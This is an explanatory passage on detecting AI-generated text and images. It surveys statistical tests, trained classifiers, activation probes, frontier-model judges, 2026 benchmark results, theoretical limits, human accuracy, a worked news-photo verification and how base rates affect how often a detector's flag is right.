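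Suppose the original passage has a log probability of −310 and its rewrites average −325, with a standard deviation of 6. The original is 2.5 standard deviations above its rewrites, which suggests that the model wrote it. A human passage might score −420 and its rewrites −422, only a third of a standard deviation apart. Text sampled from a model tends to sit near a local peak in that model's probabilities, so almost any change makes it less probable, while a change to human text can make it more or less probable.

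DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97 on news articles that five models had continued from a human-written opening, compared with 0.83 for log-likelihood. On stories, the scores were much closer, at 0.97 and 0.95. These results assume the tester can get probabilities from the model that wrote the text, which ChatGPT didn't provide. Scoring 100 rewrites is also slow. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) speeds this up by comparing each token with alternatives that the scoring model could have produced at the same position.

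Binoculars, the method from Hans and colleagues, needs neither rewrites nor access to the model that wrote the text. It uses two closely related open models and calculates

B = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity.

Log-perplexity is the log-likelihood score with its sign reversed, so improbable text scores higher. The denominator is the average log-perplexity that the same model would give to tokens drawn from the other model's predictions. It estimates how improbable a machine's own continuation would be in that context. The capybara paragraph had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human text. But its subject also raised the denominator, to about 3.0. Dividing 2.20 by 3.0 gives 0.73, which is below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flags the paragraph. DetectGPT missed it because its score of 0.14 fell just short of the 0.17 cut-off.

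### Trained classifiers

A developer can instead take an existing language model and train it further on texts labelled "human" or "machine". OpenAI published such a classifier with GPT-2 in 2019, and it caught about 95% of text from the largest GPT-2 model. In January 2023 OpenAI released a more general classifier, which in the company's own tests caught only 26% of machine text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

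Current classifiers are far better, and some also estimate how much of a text a machine wrote. Pangram, a company that sells detection software, built EditLens by measuring how much AI editing had changed human texts and training a model to predict that amount from the edited version alone. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) counts a score below 0.16 as human, 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited and anything higher as AI-generated. Some words are obvious clues to AI editing, with "notably" appearing 27 times as often in edited text as in human text and "consequently" about 21 times as often.

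A single score can hide whether AI rewrote a small part of a text or lightly edited all of it. *MixDetect* (2026) scores individual words and separates the share of a text that AI edited from how heavily it edited that share. The total is the product of the two. If a student pastes in one generated paragraph that makes up a fifth of an essay, the total is 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2. Lightly polishing the whole essay could also give 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2, though a teacher would probably treat the two cases very differently. MixDetect's totals agree closely with EditLens's scores (rank correlation 0.91 to 0.94), and they barely change when one person edits another person's writing.

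Classifiers can also miss text from a model that is newer than their training data. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes a test on 100 research abstracts that people wrote in 2010 and new versions that several models wrote. Shortly after GPT-5.4 came out, Pangram 3.2 judged 66% of that model's abstracts to be fully human, while making no mistakes on the human-written ones. Its accuracy improved significantly with version 3.3.2 in May 2026, presumably because Pangram had added GPT-5.4's output to the training data. Someone with access to a new model may therefore have weeks in which a good detector misses most of that model's text.

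### Probes on a model's internal activations

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that these numbers differ systematically between human and machine text. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, they ran texts through Llama 3 8B, an open model, and took the activations at the last token. They compressed each layer's 4,096 numbers to 100, trained a linear classifier on each layer, and averaged the results. This worked better than using more complicated classifiers. Activations for machine text were less varied and clustered along fewer directions, which may be why a linear classifier works so well.

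The researchers compared these probes with 16 other detectors on 16 collections of text, using 1,500 training examples and 500 test examples from each. The probes matched or beat every other detector when the training and test texts came from the same collection. They also usually did best on collections they had not trained on, where the layer-averaged version had AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.99. Their advantage was largest when the training and test texts came from different writing tasks. For passages that a model had rewritten in another style, the probes averaged 0.86 after training on other tasks, while the best other detector averaged 0.74.

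A probe reached nearly the best performance with as few as 10 to 100 labelled examples, so it could be updated much faster than a large classifier when a new model appears. The tester needs access to the internals of the model that reads the text, but not of the model that wrote it. For example, a probe on Llama identified GPT-4's text with an AUROC of 0.99.

### Asking a frontier model

People have long asked chatbots whether AI wrote a suspicious text, but this used to work badly. In Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues' 2026 study, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, GPT-4o was 55% accurate at telling human from AI prose on a sample of 860 documents. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 now reaches 94%.

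The researchers gave each model one document at a time and no tools. They prompted it to list revealing features with quotations, weigh them, and estimate what share of the prose and of the ideas came from AI. On a larger set of 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini flagged one and Pangram flagged none. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram at its standard price. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs, which had little to gain from a comparison showing that its product costs more.

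A chatbot's explanation is easier to discuss with a writer than a bare score, but it may not be the real reason for the verdict. Claude Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date before 2022 as proof that a person wrote the text. When the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of the model's verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

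The ability also threatens reviewers' anonymity. With a similar prompt, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. A journal editor who uses a chatbot to check for AI-written reviews could easily use it to identify the reviewers too.

### Looking a text up in past outputs

A provider could keep a record of everything its model writes and search it when someone submits a text. The search can compare meanings instead of exact words, for example by converting each passage to a list of numbers and finding the closest match, so it may still recognise a paraphrase that has lost its watermark. It also works for low-entropy text if the passage is long or distinctive enough that a person would be unlikely to write the same one independently. But the search covers only one provider's outputs, and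 nobody can keep such a record for every copy of an open-weight model.

Storing a model's answers carries a high privacy risk. The answers often repeat what the user told the model, so the store would contain summaries of medical letters, drafts of resignation letters and advice about divorces. Thieves and courts would have reason to want it. Even without a breach, an employer could run an anonymous complaint through the search and learn that its author had used a particular chatbot. Returning only a yes or no would limit what the employer learned. Deleting records after 30 days would limit what a thief could steal, but the search would then miss an essay that a student generated two months before handing it in.

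This seems hard to justify for a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. It is more reasonable for a service that a school runs for its own coursework, if students know about the record and can use other tools for private matters.

### What the 2026 benchmarks found

*A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* is one of the largest recent comparisons of freely available detectors. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,000 human texts, split equally between research abstracts, stories, news and customer reviews. They gave the first 30 words of each to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or one of two open models, which wrote the rest. DetectGPT did best of the 14 detectors, with an AUROC of only 0.742. Log-likelihood scored 0.642, Binoculars 0.590, and the three RoBERTa classifiers between 0.42 and 0.51, which is no better than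 guessing.

The best detector also depended on the type of text. A test based on how highly the scoring model ranked each token had an AUROC of 0.876 on research abstracts but only 0.511 on customer reviews. DetectGPT did best on stories, with 0.797.

Trained classifiers do much better when the text they are tested on resembles the text they were trained on. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) used two collections, one of 46,726 answers by people and ChatGPT and one of 30,000 by people and Mistral 7B, an open model. It matched the lengths of human and machine answers so that a detector couldn't simply flag long ones. Classifiers had AUROCs of at least 0.994 when training and test answers came from the same collection, but all of them did worse on the other collection. The study also tested text from five other models and two levels of rewriting, and found no detector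 that was reliable across both new models and new subjects.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each change separately in *DetectRL-X*, which has 3.46 million samples in eight languages. They report F1, which falls when a detector misses machine text or flags human text. These are the results for mDeBERTa, the second-ranked classifier, and for Binoculars.

| Test condition | mDeBERTa | Binoculars |
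|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 99.96% | 75.87% |
| New model | 99.33% | 75.87% |
| New subject area | 96.04% | 75.54% |
| After paraphrasing | 73.43% | 53.48% |

Rewriting the text hurt detection far more than a new model or subject did. Labelling AI-polished human text as a separate category was also difficult, and lowered mDeBERTa's average score across all conditions from 95.48% to 87.68%.

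Providers also update their models without changing the name, which could suddenly make a detector unreliable. In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on successive versions of the same models. Their own method treats the sequence of token probabilities as a signal, like a sound wave, and looks for patterns at different scales.

| Detector | GPT-4o: average AUROC | GPT-4o: largest change | Gemini 1.5 Flash: average AUROC | Gemini 1.5 Flash: largest change |
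|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2019 classifier | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Binoculars | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| WaveDetect, basic version | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.09 |

Binoculars and WaveDetect were fairly stable, but neither was accurate enough to judge an individual text. Liu and colleagues also used RAID, a benchmark of text from 11 older models. On RAID, the classifier RADAR and Binoculars had similar AUROCs (0.83 and 0.84), but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, RADAR caught 0.9% of machine texts and Binoculars caught 36%.

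### Why academic and commercial results differ so much

Detection results differ surprisingly between studies. In one, Pangram and Gemini caught 97% of machine text with almost no false positives, while in another the best of 14 detectors reached an AUROC of 0.742. Results can also differ for the same detector, and Binoculars has looked excellent in some tests and useless in others.

| Study | Machine text in the test | Result for Binoculars |
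|---|---|---|
| Hans and colleagues | ChatGPT news, stories and essays | Over 90% caught at a 0.01% false positive rate |
| Liu and colleagues | RAID, 11 older models | AUROC 0.84 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Continuations by four models, including GPT-5 | AUROC 0.59 |
| Quaremba and colleagues | Four writing tasks, including summaries and changes of style | AUROC 0.49 to 0.63 |

Much of the difference comes from old software. Zhao and colleagues calculated the probabilities for many of the statistical tests with GPT-Neo 2.7B, a model from 2021, and used the RoBERTa classifiers without training them on newer text. Their results give reason to doubt that a free, downloaded detector will recognise text from GPT-5, but they are little evidence about commercial detectors that are retrained several times a year.

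The gap between commercial and free detectors remains when they are tested on the same texts. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) removed passages from research papers written before ChatGPT and asked 15 models to fill in the missing text. On ordinary prose by frontier models, Pangram 4 caught 69%. The open version of EditLens caught 25%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Binoculars caught 0.1%, the same as its false positive rate, so it was no better than chance. A researcher who tests only free detectors will therefore underestimate how well the best commercial ones work.

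Commercial accuracy figures can also be too optimistic because they leave out some kinds of text. Pangram reports that version 4 catches over 99% of machine text at a false positive rate of 0.004%, but its evaluation excluded mathematics. Huang and colleagues found that it caught only 32% of mathematical proofs by frontier models when they extracted the text from a PDF. This rose to 66% after they lowered Pangram's cut-off to allow a false positive rate of 0.1%, so part of the problem was a very cautious setting. The remaining misses were mostly due to a lack of suitable training. SnapJudge, a detector they trained on pictures of such passages, caught 92%, because a picture preserves the layout of formulas that text extraction destroys.

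Small tests can also make a detector look better than the evidence justifies. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, made no errors on 200 human texts. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would have about a 13% chance of doing the same. Pangram also made no errors on Desai and colleagues' 9,687 human texts, which is much stronger evidence because it makes a false positive rate above about 0.03% unlikely for texts of that kind.

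Commercial detectors also differ in performance. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) scored Pangram at 0.982 overall and GPTZero at 0.909. Originality.ai scored 0.897, the same as a free detector, partly because it flagged too much human writing as machine-written.

Finally, studies disagree about what counts as AI text. Desai and colleagues include human documents in which a model changed a median of 2% of the words, and label their prose as AI. Pangram would call many of these documents human. A detector's false positive rate also depends on which labels a customer counts as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero each labelled very few essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". Counting "mixed" labels as AI use raised both detectors' false positive rates, and GPTZero's rose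 about tenfold when low-confidence results also counted.

The best current detectors are, on balance, very good at recognising unedited machine-written prose of several hundred words. Their results are much less certain for text that someone has deliberately rewritten and for kinds of writing that their developers neglected.

### How well people do

Most people can't reliably recognise machine-written text. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which readers did only slightly better than chance, and later models write far more fluently.

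People who often use chatbots for their own writing can be much better than other readers at spotting machine-written text. In 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked five such people to judge whether each of 300 non-fiction articles was written by a human or a machine. The majority verdict was wrong on only one article, even though some of the machine-written ones had been paraphrased or generated with a prompt designed to make them sound human. The readers noticed words that chatbots overuse and formulaic structure, as well as qualities that are harder to define, such as originality.

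This suggests that an experienced panel could usefully check a detector's result when the stakes justify the expense. It doesn't show that a teacher who feels sure about an essay is right, because the researchers recruited these readers for their experience and combined five opinions. The machine texts also came from models that are now more than a year old.

### Is there a limit to detection?

In 2023 Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues proved that detection must become unreliable if machine text grows similar enough to human text. Their measure of similarity is total variation distance, or TV. It is the largest possible difference between the probability that a human text falls in some set and the probability that a machine text does. TV is 0 when the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 when they never overlap. The bound is

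AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its true positive rate can never exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. The best possible detector therefore has a true positive rate equal to the false positive rate plus TV, up to a maximum of 1. Averaging this over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the formula. A TV of 0.5 limits AUROC to 0.875, and a TV of 0.1 limits it to 0.595, where random guessing would score 0.5.

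The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that TV is getting small. Mitchell and colleagues noted that DetectGPT still worked well on the largest public models they tried, and suggested that training a model on human feedback, rather than only to imitate text, might keep its writing distinctive. The 2026 results support them. A detector can catch 97% of machine texts with almost no false positives only if TV is at least about 0.97 for those texts. At that distance, the bound allows an AUROC above 0.999. The bound could still become important for models trained specifically to write like a particular person.

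In response to the bound, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues argued that more text can restore detection even when TV is small. Suppose a feature appears in 55% of machine posts and 45% of human posts, a TV of only 0.1 for that feature. For one post, the feature gives an AUROC of 0.55. Among 200 independent posts from one account, a machine would produce about 110 with the feature and a person about 90, each with a standard deviation of about 7. Counting them gives an AUROC of about 0.98. A social media company can often collect that many posts, but a teacher with one essay cannot. A longer essay still helps, because each passage adds some evidence. When Wu and colleagues asked mDeBERTa to separate human, AI-polished and AI-written text, its F1 rose from 66% at 64 tokens to 97% at 512.

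Extra length can't always make edited text detectable. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) calculates how much editing makes detection impossible. It compares the model with the human writer whose word choices are closest to the model's. If that writer uses every possible next word at least 80% as often as the model does, replacing 20% of the model's words in the right way can make the text statistically identical to the writer's. No detector can then tell them apart, however long the text is. Below that limit, a suitable test's error rate falls towards zero as the text gets longer.

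The calculation assumes that each word depends on a fixed number of earlier words and that the tester knows how the model and human writers choose them, so nobody can use it to certify a real detector. The calculation did lead to a practical improvement. A few very improbable words, which a human editor may have added, can outweigh the evidence from hundreds of others, so Li and colleagues limited how much any one word could count. They tested this on machine text in which human passages replaced a random 20%. At a false positive rate of 5%, the limit raised the share of these texts that the detector Binoculars caught by 27 percentage points.

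## Detecting machine-made images that carry no mark

A picture without a watermark or content credential may still contain traces of the software that made it. Detectors measure these traces in the pixels, and people look for mistakes in the scene. Both approaches work best on pictures from familiar generators, and much worse on pictures from newer generators and on files that have passed through phones, editing apps and social media.

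### What a detector can look for

*Repeating patterns.* Many generators first work out a small version of the picture and then enlarge it. Stable Diffusion enlarges it eightfold in each direction, which can leave a faint pattern that repeats every eight pixels. A Fourier transform, which splits a picture into waves of different widths, shows this pattern as a peak at a frequency of one eighth of a cycle per pixel. Cameras leave different patterns.

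Ordinary resizing and compression disturb these patterns. If someone shrinks a picture to 75% of its width, a pattern that repeated every eight pixels now repeats every six, and its peak in the frequency spectrum moves. Below a quarter of the original width the pattern disappears, because a repeat needs at least two pixels. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and because it works in blocks of eight by eight pixels, it can also put an eight-pixel pattern into a genuine photograph. A new generator that enlarges its pictures differently leaves a different trace.

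*Reconstruction error.* A method called DIRE uses a diffusion model to turn a picture gradually into noise and back. It measures |x − R(x)|, the difference between the original picture x and the reconstruction R(x). A diffusion model usually reproduces generated pictures closely but loses some of the irregular detail in a photograph, so a small difference suggests that a machine made the picture.

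This works less well when the picture came from a very different kind of generator or has been compressed, because compression alters the fine detail that the error depends on. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) retrained DIRE on their own collection of pictures. Its AUROC was 0.973 on clean test pictures and 0.779 on processed copies. Without retraining, it scored 0.414 on the processed copies, which is worse than guessing.

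A large pretrained vision model can convert a picture into a list of numbers that describe its content and texture. A developer can then train a small classifier on these numbers to detect machine-made images. Because the vision model was trained on a huge variety of pictures rather than one generator's output, the classifier is less likely to depend on that generator's quirks.

But this type of detector can still learn misleading patterns from its training pictures. *SSAFE* (2026) compares four training collections for one such detector, using a test set that includes recent smartphone photographs. Depending on the collection, the detector accepted between 29.7% and 98.3% of real pictures as real. The best result came from the smallest collection, with 10,000 pictures, and the worst from one with 50,000. Many such detectors also shrink a picture to a few hundred pixels across before examining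 it, which can erase small clues.

*Errors in the scene.* Shadows from a single lamp should all point back to it, and lines joining objects to their reflections in a flat mirror should converge on one point. An image model learns what shadows and reflections usually look like without calculating the geometry, so it can get them wrong. It can also draw hands with too many fingers. These errors are large enough to survive compression, though a small or blurred copy may hide them. Better generators make fewer errors. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* in July 2026 thought that distorted fingers, unnatural eyes and other obvious flaws had largely disappeared.

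### From one generator to the next

Wang, Zhang and Owens (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a classifier on pictures from one generator, ProGAN, and tested it on pictures from 11. With careful processing of the training pictures, it worked surprisingly well on generators it hadn't been trained on, perhaps because the generators of the time shared some flaws. But Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020), in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, found that detectors of generated faces performed poorly on images from unknown sources and weren't yet robust enough for real use.

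Diffusion models have since replaced most of those early generators. Images from the older generators are still easy to detect, and Gushchin and colleagues left them out of their 2026 collection partly because they would have inflated the results.

A classifier trained to tell photographs from generated pictures learns whatever separates the two sets of training images, whether or not that has anything to do with AI. If all the photographs are compressed JPEG files and all the generated pictures are uncompressed, it can get a perfect score by detecting compression. It will then classify any generated picture that someone has compressed as a photograph.

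REALIS is designed to remove such shortcuts. It has 1.43 million pictures, and 42 models made the generated ones from descriptions of real photographs, so the real and generated pictures show similar subjects. The researchers tested 35 detectors. They also altered test pictures with one to five successive changes, drawn from 35 types that included blur, compression and added noise. On the hardest set of altered pictures, the best conventional detector, used as released, had an AUROC of only 0.550. The best detector that the researchers retrained on REALIS reached 0.752.

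Even mild processing made the detectors perform considerably worse, largely because they began to flag real photographs as generated. When Gushchin and colleagues selected real and generated pictures that closely resembled each other, the average AUROC of existing detectors fell only from 0.826 to 0.809. Keeping only the generators whose images were hardest to detect lowered it to 0.723.

In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on pictures that had circulated online. They collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images by following news reports and fact-checks, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers checked the evidence for every label. The table compares the results of four of the ten conventional detectors on these pictures with their average results on eight earlier collections.

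| Detector | Main approach | AUROC, earlier collections | AUROC, WildAIGC-Bench | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | Pretrained features | 0.986 | 0.566 | 22.8% | 1.7% |
| B-Free | Pretrained features, closely matched training pictures | 0.923 | 0.747 | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| AIDE | Picture content and frequency | 0.779 | 0.599 | 21.3% | 12.4% |
| DRCT | Training on diffusion reconstructions | 0.754 | 0.660 | 29.7% | 14.1% |

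AUROC fell by 7 to 45 percentage points for all ten conventional detectors. Changing the cut-off can't fix this, because the detectors are worse here at ranking AI images above photographs. PE-518 was the best of the ten on the earlier collections but one of the weaker ones here, so a laboratory ranking is a poor guide to which detector to buy.

Some of those earlier collections also came from the internet. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) reports up to 97.4% accuracy on a clean benchmark, but only about 60% for most methods on pictures collected online. B-Free and another detector, DDA, still exceeded 80% on the online pictures. On WildAIGC-Bench, their balanced accuracy was 67% and 65%. This measure averages the share of AI images caught and the share of photographs accepted as real, so guessing gives 50%.

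New generators don't fully explain the drop, since WildAIGC-Bench also contains edited photographs and low-quality copies. The false positive rates may also understate the real ones, because nearly 60% of the genuine photographs came from the websites of two broadcasters, and press photographs differ from the snapshots most people post.

General-purpose models averaged 73% balanced accuracy, compared with 58% for the conventional detectors. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. These models can use knowledge of events as well as the pixels. Kimi K3 classified a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake partly because the sign had survived the wildfire, while GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as real because the light and terrain looked right. Some of the models may also have been trained on the pictures or on articles debunking them.

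Combining a conventional detector with a general-purpose model often fails to improve on the general-purpose model alone. Gemini, a general-purpose model, caught 45 of the 94 AI images that every conventional detector missed. But Yu and colleagues also tested every pairing of the two kinds, flagging a picture if either detector did, and balanced accuracy rose above that of the general-purpose model alone in only 35 of 80 pairs. In the rest, extra false alarms cancelled or outweighed the gain from catching more AI images.

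### How accurate people are

People are also getting worse at spotting machine-made images as generators improve. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* (Epoch AI) that American adults recognised about 71% of pictures from early Midjourney models, but only 54% from models released since 2025.

In August 2024, players of an online Microsoft game judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgements by 12,500 players, who were right 62% of the time. A player who answered "AI" every time would have been right more often, because about two thirds of the pictures were generated. Players correctly identified 63% of the generated pictures and, as these figures imply, about 60% of the real ones.

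Players did best on portraits and worst on landscapes. The picture they misjudged most often was a real photograph of American troops in Afghanistan, with odd light and helicopter blades that looked frozen. Only 12.6% of players judged it correctly.

Machine-made portraits can be much easier to detect. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that 1,664 people were right 85.2% of the time about faces made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Among people using phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each year of age. The decline was less than half as steep on computers, perhaps because a larger screen shows more texture, which was one of the more useful clues.

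These figures don't contradict Das's. Kim and Kim tested only portraits, from two models that were available by July 2025, and their volunteers may have been unusually interested in the subject. Results also vary widely between images. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people recognised 76% of AI images overall, but the rate for single images ranged from 32% to 99%. People who easily spot unconvincing fakes may therefore overestimate their ability to spot convincing ones.

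### Edited photographs and phone cameras

Every part of a wholly generated picture can contain evidence of the generator. Inpainting, an editing method, replaces only a selected area, so nearly all the light, texture and camera noise can remain genuine. If someone adds a bus 200 pixels wide to a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, and a detector shrinks the picture to 336 pixels across, the bus becomes about 17 pixels wide. People also find such edits hard to detect, and players of Microsoft's game recognised fewer than half of the inpainted pictures.

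Yu and colleagues compared 20 edited pictures with the original photographs. In 17 of the 20 pairs, most of the 24 detectors accepted both versions as real. Gemini did best, but judged both versions correctly in only eight pairs. One edit removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront, and someone then submitted the edited picture as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. No detector judged both versions of that photograph correctly.

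Other editing tools redraw the whole picture to make a small change. This can leave traces throughout the picture, so a detector may react strongly to a trivial edit. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, took 15 authentic photographs related to the war in Iran and used chatbots to make two versions of each. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background, while the heavy edit changed the meaning, for example by adding smoke to a nuclear site. The table gives the share of pictures that each of four commercial tools classified as AI-generated.

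| Tool | Authentic | Lightly edited | Heavily edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

With only 15 pictures in each column, the exact rankings mean little, but the tools clearly differ in which edits they flag. AI or Not flagged every heavy edit and most of the harmless ones, while Sightengine flagged only a minority of each. A user who sees only "AI-generated" can't tell whether a heavy or a harmless edit triggered the label.

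Phone cameras make it harder to distinguish photographs from machine-made images. Before the owner sees a picture, a phone may merge several exposures, remove noise, sharpen faces and blur the background, often with neural networks. Google's Pixel 10 Pro can use a generative model to fill in detail at its highest zoom. AI has therefore altered many everyday photographs that few people would call fake. A detector trained mainly on older photographs may mistake this processing for a sign that the image was generated.

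In October 2026, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detection tool had identified five pictures shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool, which suggests that at least some of its results were wrong. A denial alone doesn't prove the tool wrong, because people may not know what their phone or app did to a picture.

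Some "enhancements" are also harmful. WildAIGC-Bench includes a case in which AI sharpened low-resolution footage and added clear facial details that the recording didn't contain. Such a picture could lead viewers to identify the wrong person, yet 23 of the 24 detectors classified it as real. A more useful test is whether the processing changed something the picture is supposed to prove, as inventing a suspect's face does. Blurring the background of a portrait usually doesn't.

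### Checking one news photograph

Suppose a local news editor finds a picture online of the city's main railway station under a metre of water. The post says a passenger took it that morning, but someone made it with an open-weight model. The editor finds no credential or watermark.

The editor first saves the largest copy available and runs it through two detectors. One gives an 82% chance that the picture is AI-generated, and the other classifies it as real. This is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't settle whether the picture is fake. How much weight the score deserves also depends on how common fakes are among the pictures the editor checks. In Yu and colleagues' tests, cropping away the surrounding post helped conventional detectors catch 5 percentage points more of the AI images, on average. It lowered the detection rate of general-purpose models by almost 13 points, because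 the crop often removed a visible watermark or a revealing caption. The editor should therefore give a conventional detector the crop and a general-purpose model the whole post.

A reverse image search looks for earlier copies of a picture. It can reveal that a genuine photograph with a new caption shows an old flood, which no AI detector could do. It may also lead to the original of an edited picture. Taipei Times (2026) reported in March that a supposed satellite image of a destroyed American base in Qatar was an AI-altered Google Earth picture, from the previous year, of a base in Bahrain.

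The editor's search finds no earlier copy of the flood picture. The picture is therefore less likely to be an old photograph, but a newly generated image would have no earlier copy either. The editor should open any matching pages instead of relying on an automatic summary. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) found that the search tool's AI summaries failed on at least ten misleading clips.

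Next, the editor compares the picture with maps and recent photographs of the station. The sign has the right name, but the footbridge is at the north end of the platform, and the real one is at the south end. This is much stronger evidence than the detector's score, because a real photograph would show the footbridge at the south end (though the editor should check that the picture isn't a mirror image). Similarly, fact-checkers found that a supposed aerial view of a Jamaican hospital after a hurricane showed the wrong layout, though 16 of the 24 detectors in WildAIGC-Bench classified the picture as real.

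A correct location wouldn't have proved that the flood was real, since someone could have added water to a real photograph of the station. The editor asks the person who posted the image for the original file and any pictures taken just before or after. PolitiFact also recommends looking for news reports and other angles, because an event with many witnesses rarely produces only one picture. The poster doesn't reply, nobody else has posted pictures of a flood, and the rail operator confirms that trains ran normally all morning.

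Checking an image's source also has limits. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle receives an average of 140,000 pictures a day from photo agencies and normally relies on the agencies to verify them. But some agencies have passed on AI-altered pictures and had to withdraw them.

The footbridge and the operator's answer give the editor good reason to reject the picture, and would do so even if both detectors had classified it as real. The same checks can also show that a picture is genuine when a detector has flagged it as fake. In 2026, a tool from the detection company Hive gave a 96.9% probability that a video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café was AI-generated, and some people cited the result as proof that he was dead. According to iAfrica, Reuters matched the background to stock footage of the café, which had also posted its own pictures of the visit. The video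 was real, and Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit that blurred the background probably misled the detector.

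## Judging how much a detection result proves

A detector's result of "98% AI-generated" could mean several things, depending on the product. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) suggests it could be the probability that the student used AI or the share of the text that looks AI-written. GPTZero estimates how likely a text is to be human, AI-written or mixed, and adds a confidence level. One of Pangram's classifiers splits a document into segments and reports what percentage of them look AI-generated (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). Neither figure is the probability that a particular student cheated, which also depends on how common AI-written work is in the class and what the rules allow.

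### How often a flag is right

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. OpenAI reports roughly these rates for its watermark on short passages.

| | 1 essay in 10 is machine-made | 1 essay in 100 is machine-made |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made essays | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags (80% of these) | 800 | 80 |
| Human essays | 9,000 | 9,900 |
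| False flags (1% of these) | 90 | 99 |
| All flags | 890 | 179 |
| Share of flags that are right | 89.9% | 44.7% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but in the second one a flagged student is more likely to be innocent than guilty. If b is the share of essays that are machine-made (the base rate), the general formula is

share of flags that are right = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)),

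where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

This calculation is easier to do by hand with odds. Dividing the 80% detection rate by the 1% false positive rate gives 80, so a flag multiplies the odds that an essay is machine-made by 80. Odds of 1 to 99 become 80 to 99, which is the 45% in the table. Catching every machine-made essay would raise this only to 50%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 89%. False positives therefore matter much more than misses when buying a detector for disciplinary use.

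Nobody knows the base rate exactly, and it can be high. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that GPTZero classified 29% of the essays submitted to a master's programme in 2025 as primarily AI-written. At that base rate, about 97% of the flags in the example would be right. Using the base rate helps in deciding which essays to look at, but it is an uncomfortable basis for punishment because the same essay with the same score looks more suspicious when other people cheat more.

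A person's risk of being wrongly flagged at least once rises with each piece of work checked. Applicants to that programme wrote five essays each. GPTZero wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 0.3% of each year's essays from before ChatGPT existed, but between 0.5% and 1.4% of each year's applicants had at least one false flag. A student who hands in 40 essays during a degree, each with an independent 0.1% risk of a false flag, has about a 4% chance of at least one.

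### Choosing the cut-off

AUROC is the wrong figure to use when accusing people because it averages over every cut-off, including ones that would flag half of all honest writers. A university making accusations uses a single strict cut-off, where two detectors with nearly the same AUROC can perform very differently, as RADAR and Binoculars did in the tests described earlier. Zhao and colleagues add that overall scores give little information about which texts a detector gets wrong.

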